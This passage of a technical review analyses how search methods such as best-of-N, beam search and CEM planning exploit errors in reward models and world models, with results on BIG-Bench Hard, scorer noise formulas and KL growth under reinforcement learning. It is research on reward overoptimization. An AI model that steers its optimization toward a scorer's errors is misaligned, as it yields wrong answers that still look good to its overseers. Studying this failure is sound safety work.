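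On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while the reward model alone fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The penalty alone did best, falling from 22.9% to 22.1%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing typical answers, which are often correct, rather than from detecting the reward model's errors. Yu, Wu and Block trained the penalty only on GSM8K, so these tasks were also far from its training data.

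### Beam search and the quality of the scorer

Beam search is a step closer to planning. It keeps k partial solutions, extends each in k ways, and keeps the best k of the resulting k² candidates before taking the next step. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many candidates a scorer can handle. Suppose one candidate is correct and better than the rest by Δ, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one when the number of candidates exceeds

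n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

This is about 8 when Δ = 2σ, 91 when Δ = 3σ, and 3,000 when Δ = 4σ, so small improvements to the scorer allow far larger searches.

When every candidate has the same noise, picking the top score still beats picking at random, although Dalal and colleagues treat n̂ as the point where search starts to hurt. As with the optimizer's curse, search does harm only if the errors are uneven or systematically favour wrong answers.

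The experiment tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions, with k from 1 to 4. When steps were scored by perplexity (how predictable the model finds its own text), going from k = 1 to k = 4 changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. With a reward model trained to judge individual steps, accuracy rose by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. The standard errors are large, and the two declines could be noise, but the contrast between scorers is consistent across the three models. With the reward model, accuracy had not clearly started to fall by k = 4 for any of them, so the experiment doesn't show how large k can get before it does.

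They suggest subtracting the expected overestimate from the best score but don't test this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate wouldn't change which one is chosen, so the correction could only matter when comparing the best candidate with an answer the search hadn't selected, such as the agent's own preferred move in the Atari experiments.

### From one step to many

CEM can move much further from where it started than best-of-N does in these studies, even though it scores only 9,000 plans. With 60,000 answers, best-of-N makes any answer at most 60,000 times as likely. CEM can make a plan up to ten times as likely in each round, so it could pass that limit in five rounds, and on Wall the decline began only after 11 rounds. A flat best-of-N curve up to 12,500 answers is therefore weak evidence about 30 rounds of CEM.

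Reinforcement learning is probably a closer comparison to CEM than best-of-N is, because each update starts from the previous policy, as each CEM round starts from the previous Gaussian. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, while in best-of-N it grew with the logarithm of N. Ensembles did worse under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N in both studies that tried it.

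Longer plans also make coverage much worse. If a good plan needs five good blocks of actions, and the reference policy picks each one a tenth of the time, C is 100,000. The term √(C·ε²) is then 316 times ε, so keeping it below 0.1 requires ε to be below about 0.0003. An error in predicting an early block also affects the predictions for every later block, because the model makes them from the wrong states. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores a finished answer and has no later states to predict. Replanning can limit the effect of these errors, but best-of-N has no equivalent.

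The pessimistic algorithm could carry over to planning with few changes. A planner would sample whole plans from a model of the recorded behaviour, score them with the world model, and choose among them with the same threshold rule. The guarantee would hold for any number of plans, provided the world model's scores were accurate on average for plans of that kind. CEM's usual starting Gaussian would be unsuitable as the reference, since many of its plans look nothing like the data. The planner would also have to stop refitting its sampling distribution, which could greatly reduce success on tasks like Push-T, where a larger CEM search greatly raised success with JEPA-WM.
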